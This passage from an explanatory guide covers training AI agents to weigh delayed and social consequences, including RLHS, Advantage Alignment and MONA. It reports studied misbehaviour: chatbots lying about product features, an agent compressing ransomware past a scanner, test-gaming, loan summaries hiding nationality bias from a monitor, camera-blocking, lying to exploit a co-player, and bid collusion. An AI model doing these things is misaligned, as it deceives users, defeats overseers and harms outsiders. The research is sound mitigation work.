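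An agent that maximises its balance over the whole year should pay refunds until about three weeks before the end and then stop. One that gives later income little weight would refuse them all year. One that pays until the last day is probably counting something besides its balance, such as fairness to the customer. The tester should also run a version in which customers leave public ratings that don't affect sales. In this version, the agent that maximises its balance should stop paying refunds once it knows the ratings have no effect.

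If an agent refuses refunds even when it knows that they would pay for themselves within a month, the tester still needs to find out whether it would do the same to real customers. The tester can keep the sales rule and change only the instruction, telling the agent in one version that the customers are simulated and in another that its decisions will set the refund policy for a real machine. The second statement should be true, both for honesty and because a model that often recognises tests may not believe it otherwise.

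## Training agents on delayed and social consequences

Once a developer knows from the controls why an agent ignored a consequence, they can retrain it. Depending on the cause, it may be worth lengthening the horizon, giving the feedback later, changing the reward, varying the co-players or replacing the learning rule.

### A longer horizon

The most direct remedy is to lengthen the episode or raise γ. For language models, γ is usually 1 already, so only the episode can change. But a longer episode contains more actions, and it is hard to tell from a single score at the end which of them mattered.

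Suppose one remark in a long negotiation raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 per cent. By the formula from the worked comparison, we would need about 760 negotiations with the remark and 760 without it to distinguish the difference from chance. If the reward instead measured whether the remark persuaded the listener, and that chance rose from 50 to 80 per cent, 18 of each would be enough.

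*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes training models on games such as Avalon and Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles talk, vote, and win or lose as teams. One model learned while the others stayed fixed, and its only reward was 1 if its side won. In Werewolf the average reward peaked at 0.88 during training but ended at 0.38, and most of the other games showed no steady improvement either. Rewarding a narrower skill worked better. When the researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for identifying each Avalon player's team, its accuracy rose from about 0.55 to 0.78. These results are preliminary, and the paper describes one of its curves as a placeholder. A narrower reward also helps only if the designer already knows which intermediate skill matters.

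Lengthening an agent's horizon also doesn't help if the horizon is already long. Piche and colleagues set γ to 0.9 in their prisoner's dilemma, well above the 0.5 at which cooperating with a grim trigger player starts to earn more reward than defecting, and their naively trained language models still learned to defect.

### Feedback after the outcome

OpenAI partly blamed short-term feedback for the flattering GPT‑4o update. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose a remedy for this kind of error, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The evaluator judges advice only after seeing what it might lead to. In their shopping task, training works as follows:

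1. A simulated user with a particular need, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see all their features, but the user can't.
2. The user buys one of the products or none.
3. A language model simulates the outcome, for example that the television turns out not to have 8K resolution.
4. An evaluator who knows the outcome compares two such interactions and picks the better one.
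5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to act as it did in the preferred interaction.

Ordinary training on human feedback skips the third step, so the evaluator has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. In the new method, the score reflects the later outcome, so the return does too.

To measure the real benefit to the user, Liang and colleagues defined a "true utility". It is −1 if the user buys something that lacks the required feature and 0 if the user buys nothing. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible value is 1. They also rescaled satisfaction ratings to run from −1 to 1. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, trained with a method that keeps generating new answers and scoring them:

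| When the evaluator gave feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, users were almost perfectly satisfied, but true utility was −0.71, which means that at least 71 per cent of them had bought something unsuitable. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When it learned from a fixed set of comparisons instead of generating new answers throughout training, the gap between satisfaction and true utility was smaller but still large, with true utility at −0.51.

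A language model played both the user and the evaluator in these experiments, so Liang and colleagues also tested two trained Llama-3-8B chatbots with 200 people. Participants received a product requirement, asked the chatbot about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

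| Chatbot trained on | First rating, of 5 | Second rating, of 5 | True utility | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

The result with the smaller model shows that the simulator doesn't have to be very accurate. Its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot can't raise its score by creating false hopes. But this independence protects only against exaggeration, and if the simulator never includes a harm, such as a television breaking after a year, evaluators will never mark the chatbot down for it. The outcome in the shopping task was also a simple fact about the product, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple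 simulation may not capture outcomes that develop over many stages.

They also calculate how much a simulation can miss by stopping too early. If it stops after N steps, its estimate of the difference in utility between two policies is off by at most:

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward)/(1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the maximum error is 3.1 after 10 steps and less than 0.05 after 50. With γ at 0.99, it is still about 60 after 50 steps. These limits assume that the simulated steps are themselves correct. (Approval-based training, which keeps agents short-sighted on purpose, relies on the evaluator's foresight instead.)

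### Rewarding the group, or penalising inequality

An agent may look far ahead and still ignore the losses it causes others. The simplest remedy is to reward every agent with the group's total reward. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, cooperating adds 2 to the total whatever the other player does, so an agent trained this way has a reason to cooperate in every round, even the last.

The agent has the same reason to cooperate when its partner is selfish. Cooperating with a partner that always defects still adds 2 to their combined reward, because the agent loses 1 and the partner gains 3. Retaliating would lower the combined reward unless it changed how the partner behaved later. If all the agent's training partners were also maximizing the combined reward, the agent had no chance to learn when retaliation helps.

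Piche and colleagues measured this in a game called Trust-and-Split. In each round, two language models divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other. Neither player knows who values the coins more, so they exchange messages before making their claims. If both claim everything, they split the coins equally and each player averages 27.5 per round. If they always give the coins to the player who values them more, each averages 50. Models trained on the sum of both players' rewards earned 49.9 when paired with each other, but 17.5 when paired with models trained only on their own reward, which earned 50.6.

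*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo et al., 2018) lists further problems with group rewards. An agent may learn to do nothing because it shares the reward the others earn. It also receives credit for events it didn't cause, and this gets worse as the group grows. For example, if each of five agents' rewards contains independent noise with a variance of 1, the noise in their total has a variance of 5, so an agent needs about five times as much data to detect the effect of its own action as it would using its own reward alone. The other agents' rewards may also be private.

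Hughes and colleagues instead gave agents a dislike of inequality, following a model of human behaviour from economics. With N players, agent i's reward rᵢ becomes:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Each sum covers all the other players j. The α term penalizes an agent for earning less than others, which the researchers compare to envy, and the β term penalizes it for earning more, which they compare to guilt.

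A stronger guilt term can keep an agent cooperating when others stop, but it also lets them exploit that agent. In the four-player public goods game described earlier, a lone free-rider gets 2.5 and the others get 1.5. The guilt term lowers the free-rider's reward to 2.5 − β, while contributing would give it 2, so contributing is better if β is above 0.5. If another player is already free-riding, β has to exceed 0.75 (with α at 0). An agent with β at 0.6 would stop contributing as soon as one other player stopped. An agent with β at 0.8 would go on contributing, and the free-rider would earn 1 more than it in every round.

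Rewards in longer games arrive at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older rewards count for progressively less. They trained groups of five agents in two grid games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the field to clean a river. Harvest closely resembles the apple-collecting game of Perolat and colleagues. In both games, agents can fine each other, which lowers the sender's reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

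Guilt worked well in Cleanup, with two of the five agents regularly cleaning the river, but only when most of the group had it. Envy didn't help there, because fining free-riders doesn't make cleaning more rewarding. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but a single envious agent was enough to make the group's harvesting sustainable. It fined the agents that took too much, though the group lost a large part of its reward to these fines.

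Both penalties arrive soon after one agent gets more than the others, long before the apples run out. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. The agents therefore seem to have learned from an immediate penalty that happened to correlate with the later harm, rather than learning to look further ahead. Such a penalty fails when everybody overuses a resource equally. For example, the five GPT-4o-mini agents that each took 20 tons of fish and emptied the lake would have received no inequality penalty.

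### More varied co-players

A developer can also keep each agent's reward selfish and change its training partners instead. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models, which choose each action based on the whole history of the game. The agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma equivalent to the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. They played half of their games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating on the first move and after each possible outcome of the previous round. No agent knew which kind of partner it had.

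The agents learned to cooperate with each other under two training algorithms. They learned to defect when the researchers either removed the fixed strategies or told them at the start who their partner was. Cooperation therefore required both a variety of partners and the need to work out during the game who each partner was.

Weis and colleagues explain the result in three steps and tested each one separately:

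1. Agents trained only against the random strategies learned to identify a partner's strategy within a game and adapt to it.
2. The researchers froze one of these adaptive agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means giving the partner just enough to make cooperation worthwhile while taking most of the benefit.
3. They then trained two extorting agents against each other, and both became more cooperative.

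In a simplified example of extortion, the extorter cooperates 60 per cent of the time after its partner has cooperated and never after its partner has defected. A partner that always cooperates gives up 1 per round and gets back 1.2 on average, so it gains 0.2, while the extorter gains 1.4. The partner would get nothing by always defecting, so it does better by cooperating despite the unfair split, provided γ is above 0.83.

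If two such agents meet, each can gain 0.2 by cooperating once more, because the other reciprocates often enough. Training therefore pushes both towards more cooperation, which makes cooperating more profitable for each. An agent that never adapted to its partner would not respond to this pressure, so Weis and colleagues regard vulnerability to extortion as necessary for the outcome.

The last step was less reliable with one of the two algorithms, a standard method called A2C. Some pairs of its extorting agents began to cooperate but later returned to defection. The evidence also comes from only one two-player game and from networks with a memory of only 128 numbers. Weis and colleagues suggest that the result should carry over to large language models, which already adapt to what they read and have learned from varied text, but they didn't test this.

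An experiment by Piche and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this idea. They trained language models to maximize their own rewards, and in about half of the games the partner was an earlier version of the same model. All runs still ended in greedy play. This isn't a full test of the idea, though, because earlier versions of one model are much less varied than random strategies.

### A learning rule that anticipates the co-player

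Naive learners treat their co-players as fixed, but a developer can correct this by changing the learning rule. LOLA, by Foerster and colleagues, was the first method to do this. It simulates the co-player's next update and improves the agent's return after that update. LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But the computation required grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes LOLA impractical for language models.

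*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs less computation. It assumes that co-players try to maximise their own return and more often choose actions with a higher expected return. An agent can then influence a co-player by changing the expected returns of the co-player's actions, without simulating the co-player's training.

Many learning algorithms use an advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than the agent's average from the same state. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's own advantage at step t, A¹ₜ, with:

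A¹ₜ + βγ × (γA¹ₜ₋₁ + γ²A¹ₜ₋₂ + …) × A²ₜ

The formula has four parts:

- A¹ₜ is the ordinary advantage, and naive training uses nothing else.
- The sum in brackets adds up the agent's earlier advantages, with recent ones counting most. It is positive if the game has been going better than expected for the agent.
- A²ₜ is the co-player's advantage at the same step. It is positive if the step was good for the co-player.
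- β sets the strength of the added term and has nothing to do with the guilt parameter above. At β = 0, the rule is the same as naive training.

The added term therefore changes the probability of an action as follows:

| How the game has gone for the agent | Action helps the co-player | Action hurts the co-player |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | more likely | less likely |
| Worse than expected | less likely | more likely |

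Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for the co-player, with γ at 0.9 and β at 1. If the agent's last two advantages were both +1, the sum in brackets is 1.71 and the new total is −1 + 0.9 × 1.71 × 3, or about 3.6. Training then makes cooperation more likely, whereas naive training would make it less likely. If the last two advantages were both −1, the total is about −5.6, and training discourages cooperation more strongly than naive training would. The agent learns to return good treatment and retaliate against bad treatment, which gives the co-player a reason to treat it well.

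*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for more than two agents, which has one such term for each co-player. Duque and colleagues also prove that the added term has no effect once the agents have reached a Nash equilibrium. This keeps cooperative equilibria stable, but mutual defection is an equilibrium too, so the rule can't move agents away from it once they have fully converged to it.

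Duque and colleagues tested small networks on several games, including a version of Harvest for seven agents that see only the nearby part of the screen. In the test, five copies of the trained agent played with two greedy agents. The copies scored 1.63 on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a selfish agent with very long training scores 1. No other method averaged above 0.94. This is the largest group in which the studies described here show the method working, but the score comes from the best of ten training runs.

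### Advantage Alignment in language models

Piche and colleagues adapted the method to language models and compared it with naive training in three two-player games of ten rounds each. The games were Trust-and-Split, a prisoner's dilemma with neutral action labels, and a game of dividing hats, books and balls whose values both players know.

Under naive training, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started out fairly cooperative but stopped cooperating during training. In the two division games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before becoming greedy, while Llama and Gemma did badly at first and then moved straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the models sent each other honest messages about how much the coins were worth to them, but still claimed all the coins.

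The group then trained Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment, in eight separate runs for each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators, and defected against defectors after losing the first round. The average rewards per round in the other two games were:

| Pairing | Dividing items | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents, each | 82.5 | 27.5 |
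| Two Advantage Alignment agents, each | 109.8 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment agent against a greedy one | 82.0 | 26.2 |
| The greedy agent in that pairing | 86.5 | 30.0 |

In the item game, an unconditional cooperator earned only 68.3 against a greedy agent, which earned 141.7. The Advantage Alignment agents lost very little to greedy partners, but in Trust-and-Split they earned less with each other than the models trained on the summed reward did. They also took advantage of unconditional cooperators in the item game, earning 134 to their partners' 102.7.

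Telling a model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in the two division games. A developer whose agent faces only very simple choices could therefore try prompting it before retraining it.

The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight runs typically ended in greedy play. Piche and colleagues also tried a model from another family, Olmo3 7B, in Trust-and-Split with the same settings, and all three runs ended up producing malformed output. The strength β also needs careful tuning. Agents become greedy when it is too low, and when it is too high they can increase the added term by doing badly themselves, because two negative advantages multiply to a positive number.

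Training also requires the co-player's rewards, since the formula can't be calculated without A²ₜ. These are easy to get when a developer trains copies of its own model against each other, but a company can't normally see the rewards of a competitor's agent. The finished agent doesn't need them because it acts only on what it observes, so the developer can train it in-house and then deploy it among unfamiliar agents. Whether it will reciprocate properly with those agents depends on how much they resemble its training partners.

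Piche and colleagues tested this by freezing a model and training a new, purely selfish one against it. In Trust-and-Split, the players' hidden rock-paper-scissors hands decide who values the coins more. After about 50 training steps, the selfish model learned to exploit OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model run at low reasoning effort, sometimes by lying. For example, it claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim. Against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the selfish model learned to cooperate instead.

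A tester can use the same procedure on any retrained agent. Scripted partners test only the tricks that the tester has thought of, and few testers would think to include a partner that misstates the rules of rock-paper-scissors. A partner trained to exploit the agent can find such tricks by itself. If it finds none, the agent may still be exploitable, because a more capable partner or longer training might reveal one.

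## Deciding how far ahead an agent should look

Most methods for retraining an agent try to make it take more into account, but some safety researchers want to limit how far ahead training makes an agent look. An agent that optimises reward over many steps can learn a plan that its designers would have forbidden if they had noticed it, even though each action in the plan looks harmless.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high return from an unwanted strategy that works only if at least two of its steps are combined. In their example, an agent trained to make money discovers that it can send ransomware, and a basic scanner on outgoing code catches it. If the developers then train the agent to avoid setting off the scanner, it may learn to compress the malicious code first. Compressing the code earns no reward in itself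 and helps only because the agent then sends it. Developers usually respond to bad behaviour by changing the reward when they spot it, but here that would make the behaviour harder to spot.

### How MONA works

MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary training favours the action with the highest sum of present reward and expected later rewards. MONA drops the later rewards and adds an overseer's judgement instead:

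score = r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s. The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without seeing what the action led to. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written formula or another model.

In the bug-fixing example, an agent trained only on immediate reward takes the shortcut, which gives a reward of 10 immediately and −20 later. An overseer who recognises the damage gives the shortcut an approval of −20, which brings its score to −10, so the agent learns to avoid it. If the overseer misses the damage, the agent takes the shortcut. Ordinary training with γ = 1 would have corrected this mistake. The benefit of using approval is that the agent has no incentive to learn a long plan unless the overseer can see why each step is a good idea.

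Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this with a diagram of what influences what. Under ordinary training, an agent choosing an action has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, it only has an incentive to control the immediate result, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer within a single step, so MONA doesn't prevent flattery.

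### Three experiments

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and was rewarded when the code passed them. Another model rated the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Suppose varied tests and trivial tests both earn 0.1, and the code then passes 80 per cent of the varied tests or all of the trivial ones. Under ordinary training, the total reward is 0.9 with varied tests and 1.1 with trivial ones, so the agent is encouraged to write trivial tests. MONA counts only the 0.1 when rewarding the choice of tests, so the agent has no reason to make them easy.

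When asked to sort a list, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Across ten training runs of each kind, ordinary agents earned more of the measured reward, but MONA agents did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training, and they believe this affected what it learned.

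In the second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application, then used only that summary to decide whether to accept it. The researchers built the data so that the rewarded decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70 per cent of the time and the applicant's nationality every time. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The rewarded decision scored 1 and the other scored −1, so an agent that didn't use nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

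MONA agents scored about that. Ordinary agents scored higher and almost never triggered the monitor, because they had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants, who were to be rejected according to the data, than for Welsh ones. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, only the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply.

The monitor may not have taught the agents to hide this. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, but the ordinary agent still concealed it. They think the model tended to avoid the subject before training.

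The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, uses a small grid on which an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent can cheat by blocking the camera first to earn more. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports rates from the original project's released data. Ordinary training ended with 91.5 per cent cheating and 7.7 per cent intended behaviour, while MONA ended with 0 per cent cheating and 99.9 per cent intended behaviour. These figures check the published contrast but don't replicate the experiment. Farquhar and colleagues also applied MONA to an agent that already cheated every time, and the agent stopped cheating, so MONA does more than keep agents from discovering how to cheat.

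The two language-model tasks had only two steps each, and the camera task had at most 50 steps on a toy grid. These tasks demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how well an overseer could guide an agent through weeks of real work.

### What the overseer may look at

The approval has to come from a prediction. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on an actual outcome instead, the cheating came back. They gave each loan summary to a frozen model, let that model make the loan decision, and used the result as the approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model according to the applicant's nationality, although it was still optimising one step at a time.

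They arrange the possible kinds of approval from safest to riskiest:

1. The overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases.
3. A stronger predictor does the same, such as a research team or a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, though, and bet on a high reward without mentioning why.
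4. The overseer completes the task in a simulator or the real environment and scores the result.
5. The agent completes the task in a simulator.
6. The overseer waits for the real outcome, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

This conflicts with the advice to delay feedback, as RLHS does by showing evaluators a simulated outcome. Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight can help with single-step errors such as flattery, but think foresight is the safer basis for approval in future systems that surpass human abilities. The choice depends on which error is more likely. For product advice, where a buyer can check the facts afterwards, hindsight seems clearly better. It is riskier when the agent can influence the outcome measure over several steps.

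In most of the Camera Dropbox experiments, the approval came from a policy already known to be good. Heath replaced that policy with two small classifiers trained on sample runs, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations ran only once. An agent that rarely does anything also has few chances to cheat, so we can't conclude from this pilot whether a learned overseer is safe.

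### The burden on the overseer

Critics of myopic training object that it leaves the hardest part of the job to the overseer. Suppose a sales agent sends a customer an unusual offer. Ordinary training can reward or penalise the decision after the customer replies. Under MONA, the overseer has to judge the offer without knowing how the customer will react. In the second game of its winning match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA.

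How much performance MONA loses depends on what the overseer's approval measures. If the approval equals the true future value of acting optimally, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals the value of letting a particular expert take over after the current step, the agent does at least as well as that expert. MONA can therefore improve on imitation, and judging a plan is often easier than carrying it out. But both results assume that the overseer's estimates are exact.

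Another objection is that perfect approval is only long-range reward in a different form. Take the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, against a partner who cooperates until the first defection. Cooperating earns 2 now and 18 later, so a perfect overseer's scores are 20 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. Anyone can turn such scores, M, back into ordinary rewards:

R = M(s, a) − γ × (best M in the next state)

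This gives 20 − 0.9 × 20 = 2 for cooperating and 3 − 0.9 × 0 = 3 for defecting, which are the original payoffs. The same policy is best in both versions, and an agent trained on either may have to reason about the future.

Defenders of MONA reply that real overseers are imperfect, and that the two methods fail in different ways. An outcome reward reinforces whatever produced the outcome, including steps nobody would have accepted. A person who scores each step can reject one that looks like an attempt to gain control, even without knowing what it would lead to.

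That protection weakens if the agent can influence the person. *Open Problems with Myopia* discusses an agent writing a novel that contains propaganda for AI. An overseer who reads the propaganda may be persuaded by it and approve. Withholding it makes the overseer harder to manipulate but worse at predicting the book's effects. MONA's advantage over ordinary training is greatest where people can recognise a bad step more reliably than they can measure a bad outcome.

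In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems available then and recommended improving monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust the monitor to catch them all.

### Long-range goals from short-range training

MONA removes a training incentive, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent cares only about the present step. Researchers have proposed several ways in which an agent trained on short episodes could still end up pursuing long-range goals:

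- It may imitate far-sighted people. A language model has learned from text by and about people with long-term plans, and it may act like one of them.
- Its goal may extend past the end of the episode. "Keep costs low" is simpler than "keep costs low until midnight", and both earn the same reward if training never tests the difference.
- It may trade. A purchasing agent rewarded for today's savings could accept a discount today in return for a contract that binds it next year. It then acts on next year's behalf without caring about next year.

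An agent can also act far-sightedly because it is uncertain which time step it is in. In a variant of the button example in *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing gives a reward of +1 now but −10 at every time step after the thousandth. An agent that maximises only its present reward won't press the button if it assigns more than a 10 per cent probability to the thousandth step having already passed.

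These arguments are mostly about what could happen. A commenter on the same essay points out that common training methods reinforce individual actions, so they should teach a reward-seeking agent to defect on its past and future selves if training includes situations where it can do so. The commenter expects more collusion between these selves if developers select whole policies instead.

Krueger and colleagues found evidence for that last point. Population-based training made agents cooperate in their prisoner's dilemma, and in a prediction task it made learners accept a larger error now for a smaller one later. Each learner had to predict two random numbers that average 0, so the best guess for both was 0. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other perfectly predictable at the next step. A guess just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected squared error and removes the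 other number's whole variance from the next step's error. Without selection, learners almost never made this trade, but in large populations under selection they often did.

They then simulated a news recommender that learned only to predict each click. Showing users a topic increased their interest in it, and users who saw little they liked visited less often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Among recommenders more than 60 per cent accurate, those trained this way had changed their users more than equally accurate ones trained without it.

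The researchers tried to prevent this by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that another learner received the benefit of any sacrifice. In the prisoner's dilemma, rotation brought cooperation close to the level of plain learners, although it remained as high as 20 per cent in one setting with a small population. Rotation didn't work for the recommender. A company that trains on single clicks but keeps whichever version retains the most users each month is also selecting for longer-term effects. Choosing among a handful of versions selects much more weakly than these experiments did, so the effect may be small, but an auditor should ask how the company chooses.

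Carlsmith thinks that longer episodes make a model somewhat more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode. He discusses this in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems will fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power. Longer episodes give a model more practice at predicting distant consequences, and it could use the same habits for a goal that extends further. Carlsmith describes part of this case as a hazy intuition. But training with month-long episodes, like training with five-minute ones, can't reward a model for caring about what happens after the episode, and it penalises a model that gives up reward within the episode for something later. A model that earns high reward on purpose, to avoid being changed, escapes this penalty.

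Short episodes also carry a risk if the developer uses them to teach long-term goals, for example by scoring today's decisions on whether they seem likely to raise next year's profit. If this works, the model has a goal that extends beyond the episode, and the episode's length no longer limits how far ahead it looks. The scorer may also be unable to distinguish a plan that makes the company successful without harming others from one that harms them, so the model could learn either goal. Approval in MONA is a score of this kind, although it never uses observed outcomes. A developer who uses MONA should therefore test the agent with a consequence that falls after the episode, as in the button example, rather than infer its goals from γ.

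### Cooperation, and who pays for it

Limiting foresight removes a selfish agent's main reason to cooperate. When the discount factor γ is 0, the threat of future retaliation, a lost reputation or a depleted shared resource cannot outweigh an immediate gain.

An overseer can supply that foresight instead of the agent. In the donation game above, the scores of 20 and 3 make an agent cooperate even though it optimises a single step. But the overseer has to know how the partner will respond. If the partner will cooperate whatever the agent does, a selfish overseer should approve of defecting. An agent that meets many unfamiliar partners needs either an overseer who can predict them all or enough foresight of its own to learn from their responses.

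Foresight also supports cooperation that harms outsiders. Suppose two sellers fix a high price and split a profit of 100 a week equally. A seller that undercuts the other takes nearly all 100 once, then a price war leaves both with nothing. Keeping the agreement is worth 50/(1 − γ), which is more than undercutting is worth when γ is above 1/2. With n sellers, the threshold is 1 − 1/n, or 0.8 for five sellers.

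This is the threshold for cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs. Here, as with the cartels in Vending-Bench, customers pay higher prices because the sellers cooperate. In the donation game, γ has to exceed 1/3, so an agent patient enough to sustain a two-seller cartel would also cooperate reliably there. In general, no value of γ allows helpful cooperation while preventing collusion, because γ only determines how much later rewards count, regardless of who bears the losses.

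Farquhar and colleagues tried to test whether MONA prevents this kind of collusion. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each valued the item more highly in half of them. Suppose the two values are 10 and 8. If the agents compete, the higher bidder pays about 8 and gains 2. If they take turns winning for a penny, the winner gains almost 10 and the seller gets almost nothing. An agent has a reason to let its rival win if it learns from the whole series, but not if it learns from one auction at a time.

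The result was inconclusive. Agents under ordinary training tried to coordinate. Some told each other their limits, and others signalled them with an opening bid of 0.0001 for a high limit or 0.01 for a low one. Their rewards rose while they did so, but they always went back to competing, as the MONA agents did. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training two agents at once over long episodes. So for now, only the payoff calculation supports the argument that short horizons discourage cartels.

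### A procedure for dividing the work

A single horizon for everything would be either too short for conservation or long enough for collusion. A developer can instead go through the consequences one at a time and ask:

1. Can we list the harmful actions in advance and block them without blocking much useful work? If so, fix a rule and enforce it outside the agent, for example in the payment system. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this is hard in open-ended settings, where there are usually many ways to do the same thing.
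2. If not, does the reward measure the consequence, including losses to others, soon enough to train on and in a way the agent can't tamper with? If so, let the agent weigh it.
3. If not, can an overseer predict the consequence from the proposed action? If so, use approval, and make each step small enough for the overseer to judge.
4. If the answer is no each time, a person should make the decision.

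The horizon then has to cover only the consequences in the second group. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of MONA that counts rewards for a fixed number of steps and adds approval to account for what comes after. Unlike discounting, this gives no weight to rewards beyond the cut-off. In the camera task, longer horizons made agents better at the task but more likely to cheat. When the researchers changed the task so that cheating took more steps, they could safely allow a longer horizon. A developer usually won't know how many steps the shortest cheat takes, so the estimate should be cautious.

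Looking somewhat further ahead can make an agent do worse. Suppose one option gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100 over three steps, and another gives 0, 9 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead picks the first option and gets a total reward of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead picks the second and gets −91. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with the same totals. The developer should therefore test the chosen horizon against a shorter and a longer one.

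### An agent that buys from a shared stock

Suppose a restaurant chain's agent buys oysters each week from a bed it shares with three other buyers. A growers' cooperative owns the bed, which follows the rules of the four-user game described earlier, with each unit of stock equal to one tonne. As in that game, if the agent takes 4 tonnes instead of 2 just once, it ends up about 1.3 tonnes ahead, but the four buyers together end up about 0.8 tonnes behind.

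About nine-tenths of the agent's own later loss arrives within the next four weeks, so a five-week horizon covers most of it. A longer horizon still wouldn't make restraint worthwhile for the agent. The developer could subtract the other buyers' losses from the reward, but a rule is simpler because the safe amount is known. The cooperative limits every buyer to an eighth of the current stock. If the bed has fallen from its full 16 tonnes to 12, each buyer can take up to 1.5 tonnes, and the bed grows back to 13.5 tonnes by the following week.

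If the agent also reports the stock, the limit gives it a new way to cheat. Reporting 16 tonnes when there are 12 earns nothing this week, but raises next week's limit from 1.5 tonnes to 2. With a five-week horizon, the agent would be rewarded for this, so the cooperative has to count the stock itself.

| Consequence | Who handles it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Price, spoilage and shortages over the next five weeks | The agent | Invoices and stockroom records measure them quickly |
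| Depletion of the bed | A rule: the limit on purchases | The safe amount is known and easy to enforce |
| Limits set too high by false counts | A rule: only the cooperative counts | The agent would gain from a false count |
| Growers losing income to a buyers' cartel | A rule: no agreements on price | The chain's costs would fall, so its reward would favour the cartel |
| Effects of long contracts and unusual offers | The overseer, before the agent commits | The results arrive after the horizon ends |

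The overseer should also check agreements about quantity. If the four buyers agree to take 2 tonnes each, they protect the bed, but if they agree to take 1 tonne each to push the price down, they hurt the growers, even though the agreement can look like conservation. The overseer should compare the agreed amount with what the bed can replace, and ask whether the agreement will harm anyone outside it.

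This division works only if the cooperative can enforce the limit on everyone. If it can't, the agent's restraint mostly benefits whoever ignores the limit, and the buyers have to discourage overuse by responding to each other's purchases. The agent then needs a horizon long enough to account for those responses. The same horizon would also help it sustain a cartel, so the overseer should review the agent's messages to the other buyers before they go out.
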